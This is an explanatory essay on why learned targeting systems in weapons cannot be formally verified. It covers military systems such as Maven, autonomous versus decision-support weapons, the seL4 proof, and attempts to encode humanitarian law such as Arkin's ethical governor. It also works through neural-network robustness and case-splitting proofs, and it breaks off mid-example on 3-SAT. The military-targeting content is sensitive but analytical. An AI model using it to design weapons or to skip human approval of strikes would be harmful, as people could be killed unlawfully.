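# Formal verification limits for learned decision systems, and human approval in weapons

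## What do learned systems do in weapons, and what would it mean to verify one?

Armed forces use machine-learning software to find possible targets in images and signals, rank them, and suggest which weapon to use against each. This software is a learned system, which means its behaviour comes from parameters that a computer fitted to example data. Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, and engineers can sometimes prove it correct through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Nobody has such a proof for a machine's judgement that the object in a picture is a lawful target. Militaries that want the speed of these systems anyway have mostly settled on having the machine propose an attack and a person authorise it.

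How far a person's approval can substitute for the missing proof depends a good deal on what the machine has done before the person looks.

### One target, from image to strike

Military doctrines divide an attack in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, condenses several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In practice, the phases overlap and loop back. Dividing the attack into eight steps shows more clearly where the software is used: detect, identify, nominate, prioritise, match to a weapon, approve, release, and assess.

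In an invented example, a satellite photographs a wood with a mobile missile launcher under the trees. An image-analysis program then performs detection, drawing a box round a patch of pixels that does not look like woodland. Commanders used to wait hours for new satellite imagery. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), they now get pictures within minutes, with the target detections already marked.

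Identification means deciding what is in the box, such as a launcher, a lorry or a crane. Comparing the image with other evidence helps. In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States did this with the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a talk in which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, explained that the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one shared picture of the battlefield.

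Nomination puts the launcher on a list of candidate targets. When the candidate is a person, software can nominate them on correlation alone. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that flag someone because data on their daily habits resemble data on people already under suspicion. Unlike "this is a launcher", such a nomination is a claim that no photograph could settle.

Learned systems may also help decide the order of attack and the choice of weapon. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays reports from the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian* that Maven suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, gave their coordinates, ranked them by importance and recommended weapons based on stock levels and past performance. These are journalists' accounts of a classified system, so the details deserve some caution.

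Then someone approves or refuses the strike. If they approve it, a weapon is launched. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates does no further target recognition, but some drones may need software to guide them over the final stretch, for instance after the operator loses the radio link. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as "last mile targeting". Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, again with the help of software, and their conclusions shape the next list.

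All this now happens on a large scale. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley credited the system with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly one every four minutes. That figure doesn't show how many of these targets a learned system found first and how many human analysts had listed long before.

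Maven contains more than one learned system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, lists computer-vision detections, target management, planning tools and generative AI among Maven's functions. Defense One (2026) describes Claude, Anthropic's language model, as one part of the larger system. The question "Is Maven verified?" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which part. Wood and colleagues argue that critics and regulators should name the system they mean instead of talking about "AI" in general, because the failings of one kind often do not carry over to another. Proofs need the same specificity, because a theorem about an image detector would not reduce uncertainty about the ranking of targets or the language model's summaries.

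### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Defense Department defines the term in nearly these words, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats its wording as typical of the standard view. A decision-support system gives information or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Judging by public descriptions, Maven is a decision-support system.

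A weapon can be autonomous without using machine learning. Lundgren and Wood point out that landmines and decades-old missile interceptors fit the standard definition of an autonomous weapon, and a simple landmine contains no software. Maven's image detectors, by contrast, are learned systems that do not fire weapons. Software whose behaviour nobody wrote down and force that nobody approved are therefore separate concerns, and a weapon can raise either without the other.

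Engineers describe the person's role in terms of a control loop. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop supervises a system that acts unless stopped. If the operator is distracted or the radio fails, a weapon with a human in the loop holds fire, but one with a human on the loop shoots. The US definition therefore counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous if they can engage without further input.

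Blanchard and Bruun explain that the same error leads to harm differently in autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. If an autonomous weapon classifies a civilian as a combatant, an attack follows unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person accepts the output and acts on it. This may be an advantage for decision support, but it also changes what an engineer would have to verify. The engineer must verify the machine in both cases, but for decision support must also verify how the machine and the person behave together, and nobody has a model of the person good enough to support a proof.

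The two categories can be hard to separate in practice. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In its manual mode the operator decides whether to engage, and in its "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself, so a change of setting moves the same hardware from one category to the other. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of a UN expert group on autonomous weapons took the view in September 2026 that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

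Time pressure can have a similar effect without anyone touching a switch. The operator of a decision-support system has the formal power to accept, revise or reject its proposals, but Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) warn in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that a hurried operator may do little more than rubber-stamp them. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses gave the US Congress much the same warning in September 2026.

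Last-mile guidance can leave the final choice of object to the machine even when a human is in the loop. For example, an officer approves an attack on a launcher under some trees, the drone loses its link, and its onboard software then picks out which shape in the camera's view is the launcher.

### What is inside a learned system

Wood and colleagues trace decision-support software to the 1970s, when developers built intricate decision trees by hand, and describe a later shift from writing rules to training systems on data. Most systems that recognise objects in images today are neural networks.

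A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the network's output.

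A toy network makes this concrete. Imagine a camera with only two pixels, whose brightnesses x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and two possible answers, "launcher" and "lorry":

- first neuron: h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)
- second neuron: h₂ = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁)
- launcher score: 1.5h₁ − 0.5h₂
- lorry score: h₂ + 0.2

For the picture (0.8, 0.3), the first neuron gives 0.8 and the second gives 0 because its total is negative. The launcher score is 1.2 and the lorry score is 0.2, so the network classifies the picture as a launcher. For (0.5, 0.5), the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. The launcher score is −0.25 and the lorry score is 0.7, so the network classifies the picture as a lorry. The classification changes somewhere between the two pictures. No number in the formula represents a wheel or a missile tube.

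Developers set the weights of a real network by training it rather than by choosing them by hand. They start with random weights, run a large set of labelled pictures through the network, and measure how far its scores are from the correct labels. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats many thousands of times. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million weights. The labelled pictures, called the training data, are the nearest thing to a statement of what the developers wanted, but they only give examples of it.

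In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) contrast such systems with older rule-based aids, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. They note that rule-based software consistently gives the same output for the same input, but an image classifier with fixed weights normally does too. The difference is that an engineer can read and check the reason for each step in the range formula, but not in the classifier.

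Some learned systems could in principle keep adjusting their weights in the field. Lundgren and Wood think a weapon that did this almost certainly could not undergo the testing that militaries require before fielding a weapon, because it might alter its own program afterwards. A network whose weights stay frozen after training is more realistic and easier to prove things about.

### Verification, validation and testing

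Verifying a system means showing that it meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must or must not do. Validating it means showing that it suits the job people want it for, which includes checking that the specification was the right one. Suppose the specification for the launcher-finder is "flag every vehicle that carries a tube more than six metres long". A program could meet this specification and still flag a builder's lorry carrying drainpipe of that length. It would pass verification but fail validation. No proof that it meets the specification could expose the problem, because the specification itself doesn't distinguish launchers from other vehicles carrying long tubes.

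Testing means running the system on chosen cases and examining its outputs. Engineers use tests both to verify and to validate, and in military usage "verification" often covers tests and inspections as well as proofs. Formal verification always means proof.

Even a trivial program can show the difference between a test and a proof. Take a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers, a and b, each stored in 32 bits. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need almost 600 years to check them all. A proof needs only two cases, which together cover every pair. If a is at least as large as b, the function returns a, which is correct. Otherwise b is larger, and the function returns b, which is also correct.

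Systems that take images as input cannot be tested exhaustively. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, at the usual 256 levels of brightness, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ different values. Testers therefore draw a sample and report a rate, such as 99% correct. Amoroso and colleagues stress how hard it is to predict from such a rate what the system will do in one particular case. An officer looking at a single flagged image can infer from the 99% that mistakes are rare for images like the test images, but not whether the system is mistaken about this one. A proof would cover that image, provided it lay within the stated set of inputs. However, a single counterexample, meaning a permitted input on which the system breaks its specification, makes the claim false.

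### What a complete proof looks like

The best-known proof of a substantial program concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and which other programs may run and communicate. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, most of them at the Australian research centre NICTA, published the proof in 2009. The kernel was small, with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

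The team wrote a specification in formal logic that defines which machine states may follow each operation a program can request from the kernel. They also gave the C code an exact mathematical meaning so they could reason about the code itself. They proved that the code can do only what the specification allows.

The proof required invariants, which are statements about the machine that are true when the kernel starts and that every operation preserves. An invariant therefore holds for as long as the machine runs, and nobody has to list the possible histories. Finding invariants strong enough to be useful took a large part of the work. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines, and a proof-checking program, Isabelle/HOL, checked every step. The whole effort, including tools, took about 20 person-years. Comparing the C code with a more detailed version of the specification exposed 160 bugs, 16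 of which testing and other methods had caught.

The proof let the team promise that the seL4 kernel will never crash, overrun a buffer or get stuck in an endless loop, as long as its assumptions hold. Boeing later put seL4 on the mission computer of the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Professional attackers who started with full control of one software compartment could not break into the rest. So formal proof has already been used in military aircraft. On the Little Bird, it guaranteed the separation between programs but did not cover the software that determined where the helicopter flew.

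The 2009 seL4 proof explicitly assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code, which removed the assumption about the compiler but not the one about the hardware. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program infer another's secrets from tiny differences in timing. Every step in the proof was still correct, but its model of the machine left out timing.

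Klein and colleagues needed an exact specification, a model of the program, and stated assumptions about the hardware and surroundings. Each of these is in question for a learned system that picks out targets.

People invented kernels, so they can say exactly what a kernel should do. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a missile launcher, and if somebody could, there would be little reason to train a network for the task. The network's developers have labelled examples instead of a specification, and those examples don't determine the correct label for any other picture. "Lawful target" is even harder to define, since it depends on facts that may not be in the picture.

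A network seems easy to model because it is only weights and some arithmetic, and anyone who has the file can write out the full formula. Proving something about that formula is harder. The seL4 team designed their program with the proof in mind, and they used their knowledge of why each line was there to find the invariants. Training provides no such reasons, so a proof about a network has to work through the arithmetic itself and track, over a whole set of inputs, which ReLUs output zero. A careful proof also has to account for the difference between the exact numbers in the formula and the rounded ones a chip computes with.

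The launcher-finder also has more varied surroundings than seL4. For seL4 they are a processor, memory and a few attached devices. For the launcher-finder they include the camera, the weather, the season, every kind of vehicle that the developers never photographed, and an enemy who can try to deceive it. Amoroso and colleagues cite research in which deliberately deceptive inputs led to mistakes that a human observer would easily have avoided. A proof might well assume that launchers in the field look like those in the training data, and a crew can break that assumption by covering its launcher with a tarpaulin.

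## Can the rules of lawful targeting be written as a specification?

A specification for a targeting system would have to express the rules of international humanitarian law, the law on how armed forces may fight. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and many of them also bind states outside the treaty as customary law. Lawyers apply them when they review a new weapon, and commanders apply them to each attack. The main principles for choosing a target are distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. To specify one of these, an engineer would have to define the input facts, the possible verdicts, and the correct verdict for every permitted combination of facts.

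### What goes in and what comes out

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Some objects, such as tanks, qualify by their nature, while others qualify only through their location, purpose or use. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while it does that job. A distinction test could output a single word, "attackable" or "protected", but its input would have to include what the vehicle is doing now, what the enemy plans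 to do with it, and what military advantage its loss would bring.

Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The inputs are two forecasts with no common unit. The ICRC includes foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of damaging critical infrastructure, and notes that the advantage of destroying identical objects changes as a war goes on. Some states insist on measuring the advantage across an attack as a whole, but how much fighting counts as one attack has long been disputed.

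Lawyers resolve such cases by asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided with the information available. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that nobody can reduce this judgement to arithmetic and criticises the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which comes close to doing so. The United States and some of its allies have used this policy, which allows a strike without higher approval if the projected civilian deaths fall below a set figure. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses the same idea to set thresholds for acceptable harm in a benchmark for language models. If the cut-off were ten, an engineer could easily verify that a program never passes a strike projected to kill ten or more civilians. But the cut-off mainly determines who has to approve a strike. Whether the deaths are excessive depends on the military value of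 the target, so four might be excessive for an empty lorry but not for a missile launcher about to fire on a city.

The third principle, precautions in attack, covers what attackers do before and during a strike. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. To check this, a verifier would need to know which options the commander did not take, such as using a smaller bomb, striking later, or sending a second drone for a closer look. It would also have to check a course of conduct over hours or days, not just how a system labels an image.

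*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one classified. Sari also stresses that the duty concerns effort. The treaty's negotiators rejected a draft that would have required attackers to *ensure* that their targets were military, because they considered it unrealistic. An attacker who does everything feasible may therefore act lawfully and still hit a civilian, while one who checks nothing breaks the rule even if the target turns out to be military. A specification that only compared the machine's answer with the target's true status would get both cases wrong.

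### A person holding a long object

Suppose a drone's camera shows a person at the edge of a village, holding something long and thin. To prove that a classifier handles such images correctly, a verifier would need a function that gives the right legal answer for every image in the stated set.

"Combatant" is a legal status that depends largely on belonging to an armed force, and membership often isn't visible. A sharper camera could distinguish a rifle from a spade, a crutch or a camera tripod, but the person holding the rifle could still be an enemy soldier, a police officer or a farmer guarding sheep. A uniform would help, though many fighters don't wear one.

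Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they directly participate in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base, an act that may look the same whatever the motive. A thief who wants to sell the weapons for personal gain remains protected, but one who wants to help the other side is participating in hostilities and can lawfully be attacked for as long as that lasts.

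If the person is a soldier, the next question is whether they are surrendering. The ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and one about to shoulder it may look alike to a sensor. States have no agreed gesture for surrender. Belgium and France, among others, treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier who can no longer fight is also protected, and may be lying still, gesturing incoherently or moving towards the enemy line for help. Whether a soldier is surrendering or unable to fight can change within seconds.

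A function gives one output for each input. If a thief who wants money and a thief who wants to fight produce the same image, the correct output for that image would have to be both "protected" and "attackable". So no function over pixel values can give the right legal answer in every case, however carefully someone writes it. An hour of video or an intercepted phone call may separate cases that a single frame cannot, but intent would still be an inference, and each new kind of input makes the set of permitted inputs harder to describe. An engineer could instead require the machine to hold fire on every image that *might* show a protected person. That rule is consistent, but it would cover almost every image with a person in it.

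Another option is to let the machine attack only when the probability that the target is lawful exceeds a threshold. Someone would have to choose that threshold. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but Sari shows that authorities disagree widely on how much doubt triggers this rule. In its commentary on the treaty, the ICRC tells attackers to seek more information even if the doubt is slight. Britain applies the rule only if the doubt is "substantial", Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed level, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the danger of getting the identification wrong. Even with an agreed threshold, nobody could prove the probability from the network's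 formula. It would have to come from data on how often similar images turn out to show lawful targets.

### Properties that engineers can write exactly

Much research on verifying neural networks concerns a property that avoids these questions. Local robustness means that a classifier's answer stays the same for all small changes to one given input. Let x be an image, fₖ(x) the network's score for answer k, and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. The network is locally robust at x if:

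for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, the k with the highest fₖ(x′) is the k with the highest fₖ(x).

This specification is complete, although it contains nothing about what the image shows. It defines the set of inputs and the condition that must hold for each one, and a computer can in principle determine whether the condition holds.

The two-pixel network from the previous section classified the picture (0.5, 0.5) as a lorry. With ε = 0.1, each brightness can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Over that whole square, the launcher score never rises above 0.35 and the lorry score never falls below 0.4, so the network is provably robust at this picture. If the picture was of a launcher, the proof is still valid, but it proves that the network gives the wrong answer for every picture in the square.

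For this reason, researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which they have also proved local robustness. They check correctness against labels that people attached to the test images, but new images from the drone will not have labels.

Robustness can even be the wrong requirement, because the size of a change in pixel values is a poor guide to its legal importance. If a distant soldier holds up a pale cloth against a pale wall, the cloth may change no pixel by more than ε. A network that is robust to changes of that size around the image without the cloth must then give the same answer when the cloth appears, even though the soldier may be surrendering.

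Monotonicity is another exact property: raising one input, with the others held fixed, can move the output in only one direction. For example, a program might give each proposed strike a priority score r, using an estimate c of the number of civilians nearby. A sensible requirement would be that if c ≤ c′ and everything else is equal, then r(c′) ≤ r(c), so a higher estimate could never raise a strike's priority. This is worth proving, but the proof would hold even if every estimate were far too low.

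Aircraft collision avoidance provides an example of a richer specification. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for an experimental neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its networks takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One property requires that the network never rank "clear of conflict" first when the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and approaching fast.

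Every term in that property is a number with a unit. A collision is a physical event, and establishing whether it happened doesn't require knowing what the other pilot intended. Somebody still has to trust the sensor that measures the distance, but the inputs to ACAS Xu have a meaning before the network receives them, whereas the main job of a targeting classifier is to determine what its input means.

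### Attempts to turn the law into code

Some engineers have accepted this division and tried to formalise the law as it applies after perception, when the inputs are facts and estimates. The best-known attempt is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated in simulation in 2009, with US Army funding. It sits between a robot's control software and its weapons and allows or blocks each proposed use of force.

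The governor stores its rules as logical statements. One prohibition applies whenever "target discriminated" and "target near a cultural landmark" are both true. An attack can proceed only if no prohibition applies and at least one mission rule calls for it. The governor then searches through weapons and release points for a combination that would disable the target with the least harm. A table sets the maximum collateral damage allowed at each of five levels of military necessity: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5.

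In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in an area where it was permitted to attack. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that would spare both buildings, although the bomb might still kill the people in the taxi.

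An engineer could probably prove that this logic never allows an attack that a listed prohibition covers. But the logic relies on the perception system to determine whether the people at the funeral were soldiers. That system supplies a label such as "combatant" with a certainty score, and the governor only compares the score with a threshold that people chose before the mission. The algorithm takes surrender as a yes-or-no input. Arkin's team acknowledged assuming that accurate identification would become possible, and they invented the weapon data and the damage table for the demonstration. When the science writer Paul Hyman asked whether the Defense Department would use the design, Arkin replied that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback".

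Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, go further and write parts of the treaty as formulas. They give each possible attack a score for incidental harm, IH, and one for military advantage, MA. The proportionality test is then:

IH / MA ≤ p

An attack passes the test if the ratio of harm to advantage is no higher than the threshold p. With a harm score of 3 and an advantage score of 6, the ratio is 0.5, so the attack is lawful if p is 0.6 and unlawful if p is 0.4. No treaty gives a value for p. Somebody still has to make the legal judgement by choosing p, and that single choice then applies to attacks that commanders are supposed to consider case by case.

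Even rules that look simple are hard to translate accurately. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) of the Protocol requires attackers to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Kwik and colleagues' formula for this rule does that, but it also selects the second of two targets whenever their military advantages differ, a case the article does not cover. Their formula for minimising harm picks the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. If one attack scores 2 for harm and 4 for advantage, and another scores 6 for harm and 15 for advantage, the formula picks the second, which does three times as much harm. They would defend some trade-off of this kind, since the law lets commanders reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage. Others might read the duty to minimise harm more strictly. A proof that the code matched the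 formula would not show which reading of the law was correct.

In the design Kwik and colleagues propose, the scores would come from a program that learns to predict human ratings of possible outcomes. People would make those ratings by assigning numbers to values such as civilian life and military advantage. Kwik and colleagues argue that a less transparent method is acceptable here because the law sets no rigid standard for how commanders make these estimates. That seems hasty, since a commander who has no formula can still be asked for reasons. They propose formal verification only for the legal tests, and statistical checks for the parts that handle perception and prediction. They also concede that distinguishing combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, and expect earlier success with tasks such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones.

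At best, therefore, a proof for either design would show that the machine will apply the written rule correctly if the identification and the estimates are right. It would rule out mistakes in the legal logic but not mistakes in the inputs.

### Writing down only part of the law

The usual reply is that a partial specification can still be useful. Kekatos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that an AI agent on a military staff would work under obligations that are already written down and binding, including rules of engagement and the protection of medical activity.

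A rule can be written down and still not be checkable. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes ten rules of engagement for a language model that helps to guard a checkpoint. One bars violent force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence". The difficulty in checking this rule is deciding when the evidence confirms hostile intent. Another rule bars pursuing people beyond the checkpoint's perimeter without authorisation, which a program can check with a map, a position and a record of who authorised what.

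Many useful limits resemble the perimeter rule, and conventional software can enforce some of them during operation. They differ in what the machine has to get right first:

| Limit | Exact form | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Area | the aim point lies inside a stated boundary | navigation |
| Time | the strike falls between two stated times | a clock |
| Scale | the number of strikes stays below n | a counter |
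| Protected sites | the aim point is at least d metres from every listed site | navigation and a complete, current list |
| Target type | the classifier's label is on an approved list | the classifier |
| People nearby | the detector finds nobody within r metres | the detector |

The limits on area, time and scale depend on instruments that engineers know how to check. The list of protected sites depends on people, who may not know that a school has moved into a basement. The last two limits again depend on perception. "Attack only radars" can be written exactly as a rule about the labels the system assigns, but a system can follow that rule and still attack something it has mislabelled as a radar.

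How well a target type can be specified depends on the sensor. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy circles over an area, matches radar signals against a stored library, and dives at the transmitter. Its targets are hostile radars, which are defined by the signal it measures. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, can recognise targets from learned visual features, which are only proxies for the features that matter in law. A specification written over radar signals could come close to the legal category, although a decoy transmitter might also satisfy it. A specification written over camera images is much further from the legal category. The ICRC warns that a weapon designed to hit utility trucks used by soldiers might also hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

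The strongest argument for partial specifications is that they only need to describe a set of attacks well within the law, not the law's exact boundary. Sari discusses weapons that would disengage as soon as they detected a risk to civilians, which would largely remove the need to judge proportionality. Such weapons would be much less useful to an army, and Sari notes that avoiding all risk to civilian property would be harder than avoiding risk to people.

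The ICRC similarly holds that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must make sure that every strike it could carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Like a formal specification, this is a claim about every case in a set, and people can make such a claim responsibly only if the set is small. The ICRC therefore recommends limits on duration, area and number of strikes, and would allow such weapons only where there are no civilians and only against objects that are military by nature. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In August 2026 the ICRC urged the UN expert group on autonomous weapons to include both the ban and the limit on target types in its text.

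Sari disagrees with part of this. The duty to verify a target concerns the specific object that the weapon will hit, and when a weapon picks its own target, nobody knows at activation which object that will be. Sari concludes that a machine may do some of the legal classifying if it does so well enough, and that a weapon which holds fire below a set level of confidence is applying the rule on doubt. This may be a correct reading of the treaty. But engineers have to measure whether the machine performs well enough, because no proof about the network's arithmetic can establish that.

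Partial specifications capture much more of the law in some settings than in others. For a weapon that hunts warships in a stretch of sea closed to civilian traffic, limits on area, time and target type meet most of the requirements of distinction and leave few questions of proportionality. In a town, the same limits prevent some obviously unlawful attacks but leave most of the hard decisions unresolved. People tend to want autonomy in the less orderly settings. According to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), autonomous systems are needed where nobody can predict the circumstances or program a response to each one.

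The person at the edge of the village could be inside the permitted area, at a permitted time and far from every listed site. Of the limits in the table, only those that rule out all attacks on people would reliably protect a soldier trying to surrender. If an armed force wants to be able to attack people, someone still has to judge what this person is doing with the rifle.

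## How does a proof about a neural network work, and why does it become so costly?

Once an engineer has written a requirement in exact terms, what remains is a mathematical problem about a network f, a set X of permitted inputs and a property P of the output. The claim to prove is:

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P.

For the robustness of an image classifier, X is a small box of pictures around one picture, and P might be "the lorry score is higher than the launcher score". A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove such a claim. Most verifiers look for a counterexample, an x in X whose output violates P. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but to prove the claim, a verifier has to show that no counterexample exists anywhere in X.

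### Why an unsuccessful search proves nothing

A network can behave well almost everywhere and badly in a very narrow range. Take one input x between 0 and 1 and this small network:

g(x) = 1000 × [ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.501) + ReLU(x − 0.502)]

The output of g is 0 except between 0.5 and 0.502, where it climbs to 1 and falls back. A tester who tries 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 gets 0 all 101 times, and might conclude that g never exceeds 0.5. About one random input in a thousand would expose the mistake. A second layer could make the spike appear only when ten inputs all lie in such a range, and then fewer than one random test in 10³⁰ would expose it.

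Earlier certification work on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, point out that this cannot rule out faulty behaviour in a network that accepts a continuous range of inputs. A more targeted search has the same weakness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an entrant called SobolBox, which searches for the network's most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if none of the outputs it finds violates it. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". They are unsound because the search could miss a spike in the output and so pass a false property, which a sound verifier never does.

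### A small proof, worked in full

The following network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The claim is that y ≤ 3 for every permitted input.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities that feed into it. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and so does x₁ − x₂. A ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and their sum lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct but too wide to prove that y ≤ 3.

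The bound is too high because y could reach 4 only if h₁ and h₂ were both 2, and that can't happen: h₁ is 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ is 2 only when x₂ is −1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this conflict because it keeps a separate range for each neuron and ignores that both depend on the same x₂.

A more careful proof splits each ReLU into two cases. If its total is positive or zero, the ReLU is on and passes the total through unchanged. If the total is negative or zero, the ReLU is off and gives 0. Within each combination of cases, y is a plain linear formula:

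| h₁ | h₂ | Where this happens | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear formula under linear constraints, and standard software solves these quickly. Every one of the infinitely many permitted inputs falls in at least one row, so these four small calculations prove that y never exceeds 2 and the claim is true.

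### How the number of cases grows

Only undecided ReLUs need splitting. A ReLU is undecided if its total can be positive for some permitted inputs and negative for others. In the two-pixel network that labels pictures "launcher" or "lorry", if both brightnesses can vary between 0.4 and 0.6, the first neuron's total ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, so it is undecided. The second neuron's total ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so it is always on.

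A network with n undecided ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. Ten undecided ReLUs can give 1,024 linear programs, and 300 can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that solved a billion linear programs per second would need about 6 × 10⁷³ years to check all the combinations for 300.

The true number is often much smaller, because many combinations can't occur. With two inputs and one layer, each ReLU divides the square of inputs along a straight line, and 300 lines cut a plane into at most 45,151 pieces. More inputs and more layers allow more pieces. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit that grows like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Counting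 layer by layer gives at most about 2 × 10³⁸ pieces, which is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ but still too many to list. When the input is a picture with 10,000 pixels, geometry may not rule out any combinations.

### A logic puzzle disguised as a network

Katz and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the case-splitting altogether. They showed that a fast method for verifying every ReLU network could also be used to quickly solve 3-SAT, a famously hard logic puzzle.

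A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives. The task is to find values that make at least one alternative in every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use an example with three clauses, given here with the variables renamed:

- A or B or C
- not A, or B, or not C
- not B, or C, or D

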